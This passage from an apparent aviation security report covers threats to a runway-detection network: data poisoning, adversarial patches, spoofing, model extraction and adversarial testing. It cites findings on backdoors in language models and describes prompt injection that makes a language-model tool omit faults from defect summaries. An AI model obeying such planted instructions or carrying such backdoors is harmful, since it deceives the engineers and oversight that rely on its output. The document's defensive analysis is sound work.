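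A large clean data set may give little protection against poisoning. In these experiments, the backdoor worked in the largest language model even though the poisoned share of tokens was about 800 times smaller than the 0.125% that 250 bad images would make up in the image set. A developer therefore can't rely on that small percentage alone to argue that the images will not affect the network.

This also weakens NSA's suggestion to add clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues doubled the clean text for two model sizes and saw little difference. NSA mentions data augmentation (making slightly changed copies of existing samples) as one way to get more data. If the developer doesn't know which images are poisoned, augmentation will copy those too.

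The figure of 250 doesn't apply to the detector, because a useful backdoor there has to produce a believable box in the wrong place, which is more demanding than producing gibberish. A painted square also looks different as distance, angle and light change, unlike a fixed trigger phrase. The attacker would probably have to show the network the square in many conditions, which could take more images.

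Other differences favour the attacker. Developers usually train an image network on the same images many times. Over 50 epochs, the detector would process 250 poisoned images 12,500 times. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor, and repeated epochs would supply those steps. The face recognition result also suggests that developers can't safely assume an attacker needs at least 250 poisoned images.

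The developer could estimate roughly how many altered images a simple backdoor attack needs against this network. It would plant a harmless backdoor in copies of its own data set, with 50, 100, 250 and 500 altered images, and train a network on each copy. A more skilled attacker might need fewer images.

The main advantage of a curated set is that an attacker can't add images to it by publishing a web page. They would have to work on the project, stage a scene for the camera or break into a server, and the developer can know where every image came from. The public network lacks these protections. If its makers trained it on pictures from the web, split-view poisoning is a realistic threat to the detector as well.

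### Records, hashes and separate access

A provenance record for a runway image would include the camera, the flight or simulator version, the annotator, and every later operation on the file. The NSA recommends keeping an append-only ledger, so that nobody can remove entries without detection. If the developer permanently crops or resizes an image, they add the result as a new entry and document the change.

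Once someone finds a false bounding box, the ledger shows who drew it and which other images that person handled, but it doesn't prevent poisoning.

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel produces a different code. The developer can compute the hash when an image arrives and check it before each training run. If the check fails for a signed database, NSA advises aborting the run and auditing the whole database. The developer should store the hashes or signing keys away from the images, since an attacker who controls both could alter an image without causing a mismatch.

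Hashes and signatures can't show whether a file was trustworthy to begin with. A false label can have a valid signature, and so can a genuine photograph of a staged scene. The developer therefore gains most by hashing images as early as possible, ideally in the camera. NSA also recommends quantum-resistant signature methods, which suit aviation because an investigator may need to trust the records twenty years later.

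Dividing access to the data limits what one person can do. Annotators need to see the images but not edit them. An annotator with read-only access who wants to plant a backdoor can't add a trigger, such as a white square, to the images. The trigger has to be something already in them, such as a red-roofed hangar, which may appear in too few images for the attack to work. The developer can also have different people keep the training and test sets, so that no one person can poison the training set and alter the test set to hide it.

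Capping each annotator's share of the work gives only limited protection. If 40 annotators label 5,000 images each, one of them can falsify the labels on 200 images, which is only 4% of their own work.

### How many images to inspect

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 200 of the 200,000 images, and reviewers inspect n images chosen at random. If they recognise each poisoned image they see with probability r, the chance that they find none is approximately

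P(none found) = (1 − r × 200/200,000)ⁿ.

If reviewers recognise every poisoned image they check, r is 1 and the chance of missing all the poison is 0.999ⁿ. That is about 37% for a check of 1,000 images and about 5% for 3,000. The table gives the chance for lower values of r.

| Images inspected | Reviewers recognise every poisoned image | They recognise half | They recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
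| 500 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.1% | Less than 1% | 37% |

The review of 500 random images, counted as a barrier in the risk rating, is therefore weak even if the reviewers make no mistakes. It is weaker still if the attacker needs fewer images. With 50 poisoned images, an error-free review of 3,000 random images has a 47% chance of missing them all, and the developer would have to review about 11,600 to reduce that chance to 5%.

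The formula also assumes that reviewers have an independent chance of noticing each poisoned image. If the trigger looks like an ordinary hangar and the boxes are only slightly off, reviewers may miss every poisoned image, and a larger sample won't help much.

In a check of 3,000 images, reviewers would see three of the 200 poisoned images on average, and the other 197 would stay in the set even if they caught all three. If one label looks suspicious, the developer should use the ledger to find and inspect everything from the same annotator. It should decide this in advance, because the natural reaction to one bad label is to correct it and move on.

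Having two people label every image independently is more thorough. Software compares their boxes and sends disagreements to a third person. This catches a lone saboteur whose false boxes differ enough from the other annotator's, but two accomplices can still get false labels through. If the same 40 annotators produce all 400,000 labels, each labels 10,000 images. Two accomplices would have about 256 images in common (10,000/39) and could agree on a false box for each. Nobody knows whether 256 would be enough, but it is close enough to the published results to be a concern. Giving the second round of labelling to a separate company makes such collusion harder.

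Double labelling doesn't detect altered pixels, because both annotators see the altered picture and draw the correct box. Early hashing has to detect that attack instead.

### Filtering and robust training

NSA recommends using anomaly detection before training to find and remove samples that differ statistically from the rest. Suppose a filter flags half of the 200 poisoned images and 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 2,100 images, of which roughly 1 in 21 is poisoned, and leave the other 100 poisoned images in the set.

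Automatic deletion would also be risky, because images of snow or a very low sun are outliers too, and the detector needs to be trained on them. EASA asks applicants to cover edge cases and lets them keep, cap or remove outliers depending on the effect on data quality. An attacker who understood the filter could try to make it delete all the images of one type of weather. A person should therefore review flagged images, and the developer should record each rejection and the reason for it.

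Robust training changes the learning process so that a few bad examples have less influence. One such method, which NSA recommends, is to combine several distinct models and let the majority decide. If the developer splits the images at random among five networks, each receives 40,000, of which about 40 are poisoned. If the number of poisoned images matters more than their share, as it did for language models, 40 may be too few to plant a backdoor even if 200 would have been enough.

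An attacker could respond by poisoning 1,000 images, but a perfect check of 1,000 images would then miss them all less than 1% of the time. Splitting the data therefore makes inspection more effective. But the drawbacks are considerable, because each network learns from only a fifth of the data and will probably be less accurate, and the aircraft computer has to run all five. If all five start from the same public network, they may also share any backdoor it contains.

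Further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors. Souly and colleagues continued training their English-to-German models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoors weakened at different rates depending on how the poison had entered the training data, and the team could not explain why.

### Pre-trained networks and other components

Developers who adapt a public network to a new task often freeze its early layers, which detect simple features such as edges and colours, and train only the later ones. EASA applies most of its learning assurance objectives to this practice, known as transfer learning. The new training doesn't change the frozen layers, so part of a backdoor could survive in them.

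EASA's objectives for reused models were not designed to find sabotage. The impact assessment under RU-01 covers compatibility, documentation, licences and the required development level, but not tampering. Under RU-03, the applicant analyses the functions it doesn't need and prepares to deactivate them, which makes sense for documented functions but can't cover a backdoor the applicant doesn't know about.

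The NSA suggests asking the model's provider to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. Because this covers only known compromises, a provider who never checked the data could truthfully sign it. The applicant should therefore also ask how the provider filtered the data and what tests support the claim.

Attackers can breach model repositories. In May 2024, Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and download models, disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. The company suspected that the intruders had reached some of the secrets stored there, such as access keys. The incident does not show that anyone poisoned the site's models.

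The developer should download one fixed version of the public network, record its hash and keep a copy. A hash published on the same site is weak evidence that the file is unaltered, because an intruder might replace both. Files in some saved-model formats can run code when opened, so the developer should first open the file on an isolated machine.

A component inventory lists every library, model, data set and tool in the project, with its version, source and hash. After an incident like the tampering with a PyTorch dependency in December 2022, a developer can use the inventory to check within minutes whether the project used the affected version. The inventory helps only after somebody has discovered the tampering.

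Training the detector from scratch on the developer's own images would avoid the public network. This may reduce accuracy, but 200,000 images is a fairly large set for a single kind of object. The applicant should at least measure the difference before accepting a component whose history it can't check.

### The training environment and its tools

Someone who controls the training server could add a few lines to the data-loading code that insert the trigger into 250 images in memory, just before they are passed to the network. The stored images would be unchanged, so every hash on disk would still match. The developer therefore has to protect the training code as carefully as the data, for example by running training on a server without internet access, accepting only reviewed and signed code, and keeping logs where the training staff can't change them.

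A second team could also repeat the training on a separate machine, with the same data, code and random starting values. If the weights differ, someone may have tampered with one of the machines. But graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so the weights can differ slightly even without tampering, unless the developer forces a fixed order, which slows training. Comparing the weights also won't reveal tampering in the shared data or code, because it would affect both runs.

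DO-330, known in Europe as ED-215, is aviation's standard for software tools. A developer must qualify a tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its purpose, when the tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output separately. There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool that could introduce an error into airborne software needs TQL-3 if the software is at development assurance level C and TQL-4 at level D. A tool that could only fail to detect an error needs TQL-5.

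For the runway detector, the training program and the conversion tool could both introduce errors, while the script that compares two annotators' boxes could only fail to detect them. It is not settled how ED-215/DO-330 applies to training. Under LM-03, EASA asks the applicant to document what credit it seeks from the training environment and to qualify the environment accordingly, but doesn't say how. Its concept paper mentions ED-215/DO-330 only for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slower simulations, and leaves the details to a later issue.

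For accidental faults, an applicant can reasonably test the finished network instead of seeking credit from the training program, since a serious bug in the training code will usually show up as poor performance. These tests don't rule out sabotage, because a backdoored network passes them too. For security purposes, the applicant should therefore treat the training program's output as only partly verified, even if the program needs no formal qualification.

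Qualification shows only that a tool meets its requirements. A training program that works perfectly will still produce a model with a backdoor if the training images are poisoned. Qualification also covers only a particular version of the tool, so before each run the developer has to check that the copy on the server is that version.

Converting a trained network is easier to secure than training it. When a tool quantises the weights, a second, independently written program can recompute every stored weight from the original and compare the results. This would catch tampering even if the trigger is unknown, because it doesn't depend on the choice of test images, whereas testing the network on the same images before and after conversion won't reveal a change that only a trigger activates.

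### Rating the altered labels again

Suppose the developer now hashes images in the camera, gives annotators read-only access and has a second company label every image. An attacker would then need help at both companies to put false boxes on the same images. On the scale assumed for the runway detector, these controls could raise the difficulty of the attack from moderate to high and make the risk acceptable.

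The new rating depends on the two companies being separate barriers. If both keep their labels on servers connected to the internet, a capable attacker might break into both in the same way. The rating would be firmer if the second labelling took place on an isolated network. The rating also applies only to altered labels, and the applicant has to rate the public network and the training server separately.

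The applicant can reuse much of its learning assurance evidence for these controls, but EASA's data quality requirements don't cover deliberate corruption. EASA leaves that subject to its provisions for organisations, where ORG-02 names unauthorised changes to the training, validation and test sets. The duties under Part-IS also apply there. A data team that reads only the data objectives could miss these provisions. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a planned report on information security concerns in developing AI-based aviation systems, with a target date of December 2026. Until guidance is agreed, the applicant has to explain for each control what the existing evidence does not cover.

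| Control | Evidence that can carry it | What the evidence misses when tampering is deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Origin of data (DA-04); traceability from data sets to sources (DM-07) | False entries by authorised people; anything before the point the applicant declares as the origin |
| Hashes and signatures | Data integrity requirements (DA-04); configuration management (CM-01) | Tampering before the first hash, or by someone who holds a signing key |
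| Separate access | Independence of the three data sets (DM-06); process assurance (QA-01) | One person with write access to data sets that have no images in common |
| Label checks | Annotation quality (DM-02-SL); data accuracy (DM-07) | A few false labels in a large set; altered pixels with correct labels |
| Outlier filtering | Records of pre-processing and outlier handling (DM-04) | Poisoned images that resemble ordinary ones |
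| Robust training | Stability of the learning algorithm when training data vary (LM-11) | Changes chosen for their combined effect, if the analysis uses random ones |
| Checks on pre-trained models | Impact assessment and analysis of functions (RU-01 to RU-03) | A hidden function that appears in no documentation |
| Component inventory | Identification and versions of data, models and tools (CM-01) | A correctly identified component that was malicious from the start |
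| Controlled training environment | Identified environment (LM-02); reproducible training (LM-07-SL) | Poison in the shared data or code, which every run reproduces |
| Tool qualification | Credit sought from the environment (LM-03), with DO-330/ED-215 as a possible method | A tool that works correctly on poisoned data; a tampered copy of a qualified tool |

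## Protecting the model in operation

Even if the training data are clean, an attacker can still change what the runway detector's camera sees, send false data to the systems around the detector, or study a spare unit until they find a weakness. The painted markings also remain a concern, because the map check doesn't flag a false box within 50 metres of the runway.

### How evasion works

As Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023) explain in *Security and Privacy of AI*, training and evasion rely on the same calculation. The developer adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The attacker leaves the weights alone, works out how each pixel affects the loss, and adjusts the pixels to make it larger:

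maximise ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) over δ, with no pixel changed by more than ε.

Here x is the camera image, y is the correct box, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the limit on it. As before, f_θ is the network and ℓ is its loss. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro also give a version that searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The severity of a misplaced box depends on how far it moves, so the applicant also needs the maximum error that a change within a stated limit can cause.

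A linear model shows how small changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight, adds up the results and reports a runway if the total is above zero. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, which is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary picture, and always in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by

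10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.

An image that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, and the model no longer reports a runway. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equal in magnitude, random changes typically shift the score by 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth as much. The applicant therefore learns very little about evasion from a test with random camera noise.

The attacker can get the same shift by changing a small area. Changing 400 pixels, or 4% of the picture, by 0.5 each also lowers the score by 400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2. A printed patch works roughly like this. It is plainly visible, and an analysis that limits changes to 0.02 per pixel would exclude it. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro instead define patch attacks by the set of patches available to the attacker, with limits on size and shape. For the runway detector, that set might include anything a person could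 lay out on a one-hectare field.

A neural network isn't linear, so the attacker takes many small steps and recalculates the direction after each one. This search can miss the worst change, so a developer who runs it and finds nothing hasn't shown that no harmful change exists.

### Patterns seen from the air

An attacker in the field can't set pixels directly. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed vehicle-roof decals limited to the colours a particular printer could produce, the flat area of the roof and the detail visible from altitude. In their set-up, a two-metre decal was about 36 pixels wide in the image, so fine texture disappeared.

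The runway detector would lose even more detail because its camera views the ground at a shallow angle. If one pixel covers 0.36 metres from side to side at two kilometres, then on a 3-degree approach it covers about 7 metres of ground along the line of flight. The attacker would need shapes tens of metres long, and their appearance would change as the aircraft came closer.

In simulation, the decals of Shrestha and colleagues had little effect on object detectors, raising the failure rate by at most 2.6 percentage points compared with control decals of the same size. The team detected no effect when it tested printed decals outdoors, but that test could rule out only success rates above 13.3%. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the attack may have worked as well outdoors as in simulation.

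Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found a larger effect. They knew the detector's weights and filmed cars with printed patches from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. At 40 metres, patches on the roof cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In one test at 60 metres, confidence fell only to 75% of normal. These ratios don't measure how often the detector missed a car.

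Patches on the ground around the car were the most effective in Woo and Lee's digital tests, where they reduced confidence by 86%. Outdoors at 40 metres, they were less effective than the roof patches, leaving confidence at 43% of its normal level in one test and 75% in another. The weaker outdoor results are relevant to the runway detector because an attacker can usually alter only the surroundings of a runway. But they offer little reassurance, since a runway is much larger than a car and the attacker may have a whole field in which to place patches.

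Some of the effect probably comes from simply covering part of the car. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 56% to 20%, while the optimised pattern cut it to 6%. An applicant should therefore always test a non-optimised pattern of the same size. If that also fools the detector, the ordinary safety assessment should cover the problem too, because a farmer could cause it by accident with a sheet of plastic.

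An earlier paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett et al., 2022), found printed patches "entirely ineffective" in desert scenes, but Woo and Lee's results make it hard to generalise from that.

### Road signs, drones and light

Attacks that work on research models often fail on commercial products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put patches on STOP and 25 mph signs and tested four commercial car models. They designed the patches on public sign-recognition models because they didn't know what the cars used. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, two succeeded, a rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

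However, the average is the wrong figure for a risk rating. Wang and colleagues also found that an attack could work every time against a particular function of a particular car. An attacker who can buy the same model of car only has to find one combination that works.

Wang and colleagues think the low success rate may be due to memory. Once the cars they tested have recognised a sign, they store it until they pass it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments and the results are independent. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment hides it throughout with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An attack with only a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.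 If the runway detector stored boxes in the same way, it would be harder to hide a runway from it but easier to make it show a false one. It should therefore need several consistent images before it shows a new box.

Consistency checks have limits. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih et al., 2025) attacked drones that follow a person by keeping the box around that person at a constant size. A patterned umbrella made the box shrink, so the drone flew closer, as if the person were moving away. The team designed the pattern to have a steady effect over time so that it would pass consistency checks. The attack succeeded in every test on drones whose tracking model the team knew, and it also affected three commercial drones. The work mainly concerned drones within 20 metres of their target, much closer than an aircraft on approach is to the runway. It is still a warning for anyone planning to connect the runway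 detector to an autopilot, because each wrong correction would change the next image.

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters on a road that made a car's detector report objects that weren't there. The attack's success depended heavily on lighting, print colour and reflectivity, while wrinkles in the poster usually only shifted the false object's position. The researchers expected the attack to work poorly in rain or at night but didn't test it in those conditions.

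Attacks with projectors and lasers leave nothing behind for an inspector to find. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that projected patterns hid every test sample from the detector, but there were few samples and the room was nearly dark. A projector would have trouble competing with daylight on an airfield. Lasers are brighter, and *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) cites a laser attack on traffic-light recognition that worked from up to 25 metres. Dazzling the runway camera takes less precision than causing a false detection, so the applicant should assess the two separately.

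On this evidence, the applicant can't yet raise the difficulty rating of the painted-marking attack from low to moderate. The studies of cars seen from above suggest that such an attack is hard, but none of the trials resembles an approach to a runway.

### False data from working sensors

In a spoofing attack, someone sends false data to a sensor or receiver, and the model may respond exactly as its developer intended. For example, aircraft use ADS-B to broadcast their own positions. If an attacker broadcasts the position of an aircraft that doesn't exist, a traffic model that warns the pilots is working correctly. An attacker can also fake satellite navigation signals or the radio beams of an instrument landing system.

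The applicant can tell spoofing from evasion by asking whether a perfect model would have given the same answer from the same inputs. If so, the attack is spoofing, and the applicant has to protect against it by checking the data, because more training won't help. For example, a false ADS-B report might have no matching radar return.

The runway detector uses only images as input, but its map check uses the aircraft's position. An inertial unit, which estimates position from the aircraft's own movements, can help detect a false satellite position. If its estimate drifts by one kilometre an hour, the error reaches 50 metres, the full tolerance of the map check, three minutes after the last trustworthy position. An attacker who shifts the satellite position slowly could stay within that error. The applicant therefore has to decide how long the map check remains valid without another reliable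 source of position.

### Oracle attacks on a service and on a sealed unit

Copying is easiest to explain with the linear model. An all-black image reveals the score's constant term, if there is one. An image with a single white pixel then reveals that pixel's weight. After 10,001 images, one all-black and one for each pixel, the attacker has the whole model. A neural network's weights are harder to recover this way, but the attacker can train a proxy on its outputs.

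In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a record was in the training set. This works because models often fit their training examples better than new ones, so an unusually confident answer suggests that the record was in the training set. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker starts with a rough guess and keeps changing it until the model's answers suggest that the guess resembles the training data. Both attacks can expose patients whose records were used to train a medical model. They matter much less for pictures of public runways, unless the collection also includes restricted airfields.

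How easily an attacker can do any of this depends on how they reach the model.

| | Public online service | Sealed airborne unit |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Open an account | Buy, borrow or steal a unit |
| Number of questions | The provider can set a limit | No limit on a workbench |
| Chance of detection | The provider can log unusual requests | Nobody sees the tests |
| Location of the weights | The provider's servers | The attacker's hands, though perhaps encrypted |
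| Repair after a leak | The provider can replace the model centrally | Every aircraft needs an approved update |

An attacker needs 50 days to send 50,000 images to an online service that allows 1,000 a day, but less than an hour and a half to send them to a unit that processes ten a second. The seal on the unit therefore protects the model less than it appears to.

Experts disagree about how easily a buyer could extract the model. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no effective general method existed for reverse-engineering commercial sign-recognition systems. A year later, Xie and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, wrote that it was feasible to buy a drone and recover its tracking model. Both may be right, because the products differ. For equipment that will fly for decades, the applicant should assume that someone will eventually extract the model.

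### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection can't affect the installed detector, but it can affect software on the ground. A maintenance company could use a tool built on a language model to summarise defect reports and suppliers' documents. Someone could hide an instruction in one of those documents to leave out a fault. The tool receives both its real instructions and the document as text, and no known method reliably stops it from following instructions hidden in the document.

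The company should therefore limit what the tool can do, for example by letting it read records but not change or close them. An engineer can check the original report before signing off any work, and ordinary software can compare the defects in the summary with those in the maintenance database. Both checks reduce the time the tool saves.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer searches for a harmful change to each training image and trains the network on the result:

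choose θ to minimise the average over training images of [the maximum of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) over allowed δ].

If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation, so a three-day run takes about a month. The network may also become less accurate on ordinary images. It learns to resist only the kinds of change that the developer allowed, and adding a new kind after the model is frozen means retraining and reverifying it.

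Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) tried adversarial training on runway images in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*. The network's average error on synthetic images rose from 19.5% without an attack to 21.4% with one. On 103 pictures from real landings, it rose from 26.3% to 29.0%. The increases are small, but the team used the same attack algorithms for training and testing and changed the pixels digitally. The results therefore don't show how the network would react to an unfamiliar attack or a physical one, such as a painted field.

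Training the model against adversarial patches may be closer to what the applicant needs. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025) reports that this training reduced attack success in simulated drone tracking, even when the attacker adapted to the defence. Results could differ with real cameras and weather.

### Rejecting suspicious images

Ordinary software can reject an image with a wrong time stamp, a frozen picture or large areas of pure white, which may indicate a laser. It can also verify a cryptographic code attached by the camera, which stops someone from altering images on the cable. These checks need few resources and engineers know how to verify them, but a sharp picture of a painted field would pass them all. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a dedicated real-time defence against laser attacks on car cameras.

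Out-of-distribution detection scores each image by how much it differs from the training data. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) warns that simple methods often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping scores, so a threshold strict enough to reject the unfamiliar inputs also rejects some familiar ones, while a looser threshold lets some unfamiliar inputs through. False runway markings are also hard to detect this way because they resemble markings that are common in the training data.

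Uncertainty measures have a similar weakness. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) adds a margin to each predicted bounding box, sized so that the true runway falls inside in a chosen share of cases. That share holds only if new images resemble those the developer used to set the margin, and an attacker can ensure that they don't.

### Checking the box by other means

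If the system also uses a different kind of sensor, an attacker has to fool two sensors that rely on different physical processes. White paint that resembles a runway in an ordinary camera image may look different in an infrared or radar image. The extra sensor adds weight and cost, and it may work badly in the same fog that impairs the camera. Attackers may also target the software that combines the sensor data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving vehicles, treats this as an emerging threat. Adding a second network to the same camera is cheaper, but the two-detector calculation showed that it helps less against attacks than its accidental error rate suggests.

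A conventional monitor applies written rules to the network's output. It could reject a box that is the wrong shape for a runway or jumps sideways between images. Its code is short enough to trace to requirements, which makes it much easier to certify than another network. Rules about shape and steadiness won't catch a pattern that produces a plausible, steady box, as the umbrella did. The map check could still catch such a box if it were far enough from the runway.

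### Falling back to a safe state

When a check fails, the detector should remove the box, warn the pilots and record what happened. It should then stay off for the rest of the approach unless the pilots switch it back on, because a box that kept disappearing and returning could distract them when they have the least time.

The runway detector can be switched off safely because the pilots can land without it. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* lists what currently supports a landing, including two pilots, the instrument landing system and GPS, and notes that the industry is moving towards single-pilot operation. If the detector later replaces one of these supports, switching it off may no longer be safe. An automated aircraft might have to abandon the approach, which requires fuel and another way to navigate.

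An attacker can also trigger the fallback. Someone with a laser might not be able to move the box but could make it disappear just before landing. The applicant should therefore rate the loss of the box at the worst moment as a separate threat condition.

### Where security advice conflicts with certification

ENISA suggests adding random noise to each input so that an attacker can't predict the model's response, but certification tests rely on the same image producing the same answer. The developer could generate the noise from a recorded starting value, which would let a tester repeat any failure. That value would have to stay secret in flight, and testers would have to run each test image many times with different noise.

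The benefit of random noise may not justify this work. Shrestha and colleagues optimised their decals to work on average across many views and printing variations, and an attacker could include the random noise in that average. A fixed, fully tested input filter seems the better choice for the runway detector.

Secrecy also conflicts with safe use and certification. ENISA recommends revealing less about the model, for example by giving users its answer without the probability. It also warns that models whose decisions are easier to understand can be easier to attack. But pilots need to know when not to trust the model, and the authority can't judge a network whose design and data it hasn't seen.

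The applicant can disclose everything to the authority confidentially and show the crew only whether the box is valid or unavailable. The exact confidence score can stay inside the unit, accessible to authorised maintenance staff. This slows an attacker down, but ENISA notes that attackers may get around such limits by sending more queries.

Encrypting the stored weights makes them harder to copy, but the unit has to decrypt them to use them, and someone with the right equipment may be able to read them at that point. Encryption also does not stop an attacker from feeding images into the camera input. Someone must manage the keys for as long as the aircraft flies, and if every unit uses the same key, breaking one unit exposes the whole fleet. The applicant should therefore test the detector against an attacker who knows the weights, and treat secrecy as an extra barrier.

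Rejecting doubtful inputs can make the display less available. Suppose the camera sends ten images a second during a three-minute approach, and the check rejects one good image in 1,000. If a single rejection switched off the display and the errors were independent, pilots would lose the box on about 83% of approaches. Waiting for five rejections in a row would prevent most of these losses, but a false box would stay on the display about half a second longer.

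When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose someone attacks one landing approach in 100,000, and the system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm on 1% of normal approaches. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real, and pilots would soon learn to ignore them. The applicant has to agree both a detection rate and an acceptable false-alarm rate with the authority.

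| Control | Main cost | Evidence for the aviation authority |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Longer training; possible loss of accuracy | Training records under learning assurance; results on clean and attacked images for IS-03 |
| Input checks | Rejection of some good images | Requirements, code and tests under DO-178C |
| Out-of-distribution detection | False alarms; missed attacks that look familiar | Link to the operational design domain; measured rates of false and missed rejections |
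| Dissimilar sensors | Weight, price and upkeep | Analysis of shared failures; tests of attacks that affect both sensors |
| Conventional monitor | Extra software; dependence on its own inputs | DO-178C evidence at the required development assurance level; security assurance level for the measure |
| Limits on outputs | Less information for crew and maintenance staff | Interface specification; trials showing that pilots still have what they need |
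| Encrypted model | Key management for the life of the aircraft | Key procedures; analysis of what an attacker could extract from a unit |
| Reversion to a safe state | Loss of the function, perhaps at a moment the attacker chooses | Safety assessment of that loss; simulator trials with pilots |

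## Testing whether the controls work

The applicant has lowered the risk from painted markings by adding a map check and the risk from altered labels by hiring a second labelling company. Both reductions depend on the controls working against someone trying to defeat them. Under IS-03, the applicant should provide evidence of this, but EASA sets no pass mark. The evidence ranges from a report that a few attacks failed to a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. Proofs are stronger but cover far fewer kinds of attack, so the applicant will usually need both tests and proofs.

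### Writing a claim that a test can disprove

"The detector is robust" is too vague to test. For the painted field, the applicant could claim that no flat pattern of up to one hectare beside the runway moves the displayed box by more than 20 metres without a warning. The 20 metres is invented, and a real limit would have to come from trials with pilots. The test plan then states what the attacker is assumed to know. Someone will probably extract the weights during the decades the equipment is in use, so the testers should have the weights and a description of every control.

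They also have to attack the controls together with the network, by searching for a pattern that solves

maximise d(x + δ) − μ · A(x + δ) over all allowed patterns δ.

Here x is the camera image, d is how far the box moves, A is how close the controls come to raising an alarm, and μ is the weight given to avoiding an alarm. The second term makes the search look for shifts of 49 metres, just inside the map check's tolerance. Without it, the search may produce patterns that move the box 300 metres and trigger the map check every time, and the testers would then report that the check stops every attack.

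An average success rate can understate what an attacker can achieve. Suppose three patterns each fool the detector on 10 of 100 recorded approaches, with no overlap. The average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who can choose the pattern for each approach succeeds on 30 of them. The test report should therefore give the largest shift that any attack caused on each approach.

If 300 independent test flights over a printed pattern produce no false box, that pattern's success rate in those conditions is probably below 1%, but a better pattern could still work the first time.

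EASA partly covers attack testing under LM-13, the objective on the trained model's robustness, which calls for "adversarial" test cases. The matching objective for the converted model, IMP-10, mentions edge cases and inputs outside the design domain but not adversarial ones. An applicant could therefore satisfy the wording of both objectives by attacking the network on a workstation, without ever attacking the version installed on the aircraft. Testers should replay the strongest attacks on the aircraft computer, because quantisation can change the network's response.

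EASA also suggests adding adversarial inputs to the training data and retraining the network. Those inputs can no longer serve as test evidence, so the testers have to search for new ones on the retrained network.

### Defences that failed under stronger tests

Researchers have repeatedly defeated published defences that had passed their developers' own tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) showed how to bypass ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference. Seven relied on disrupting the attacker's calculation, and the paper's attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

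This kind of defence can mislead its developers. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the network processes the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so an attacker who calculates each pixel's effect gets zero almost everywhere and the search stalls. But the harmful patterns still exist, and the attacker can find them by calculating as if the filter weren't there, then checking the result with the filter on.

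In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defences, even though the developers had already tried to test them against attackers who knew how the defences worked. The team picked the thirteen as teaching examples, so this is not a failure rate for defences in general, but it is a good reason to have someone other than the developer attack the control.

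Athalye and colleagues list signs that a test was too weak. For example, random changes may cause failures that the directed search missed, or a one-step attack may do better than one that takes many steps. An assessor can also ask for results with no limit on how much the attack may change the image. An attacker who may replace the whole image can remove the runway from it, so the success rate should reach 100%. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack.

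Standard benchmarks make defences easier to compare. One uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong defence that reached 74% accuracy under a standard set of attacks, while the best models get nearly 100% on the unaltered pictures. The benchmark includes no printed patterns or moving cameras, so its scores can't be used to set a pass mark for the runway detector.

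### Proving a property for a whole region

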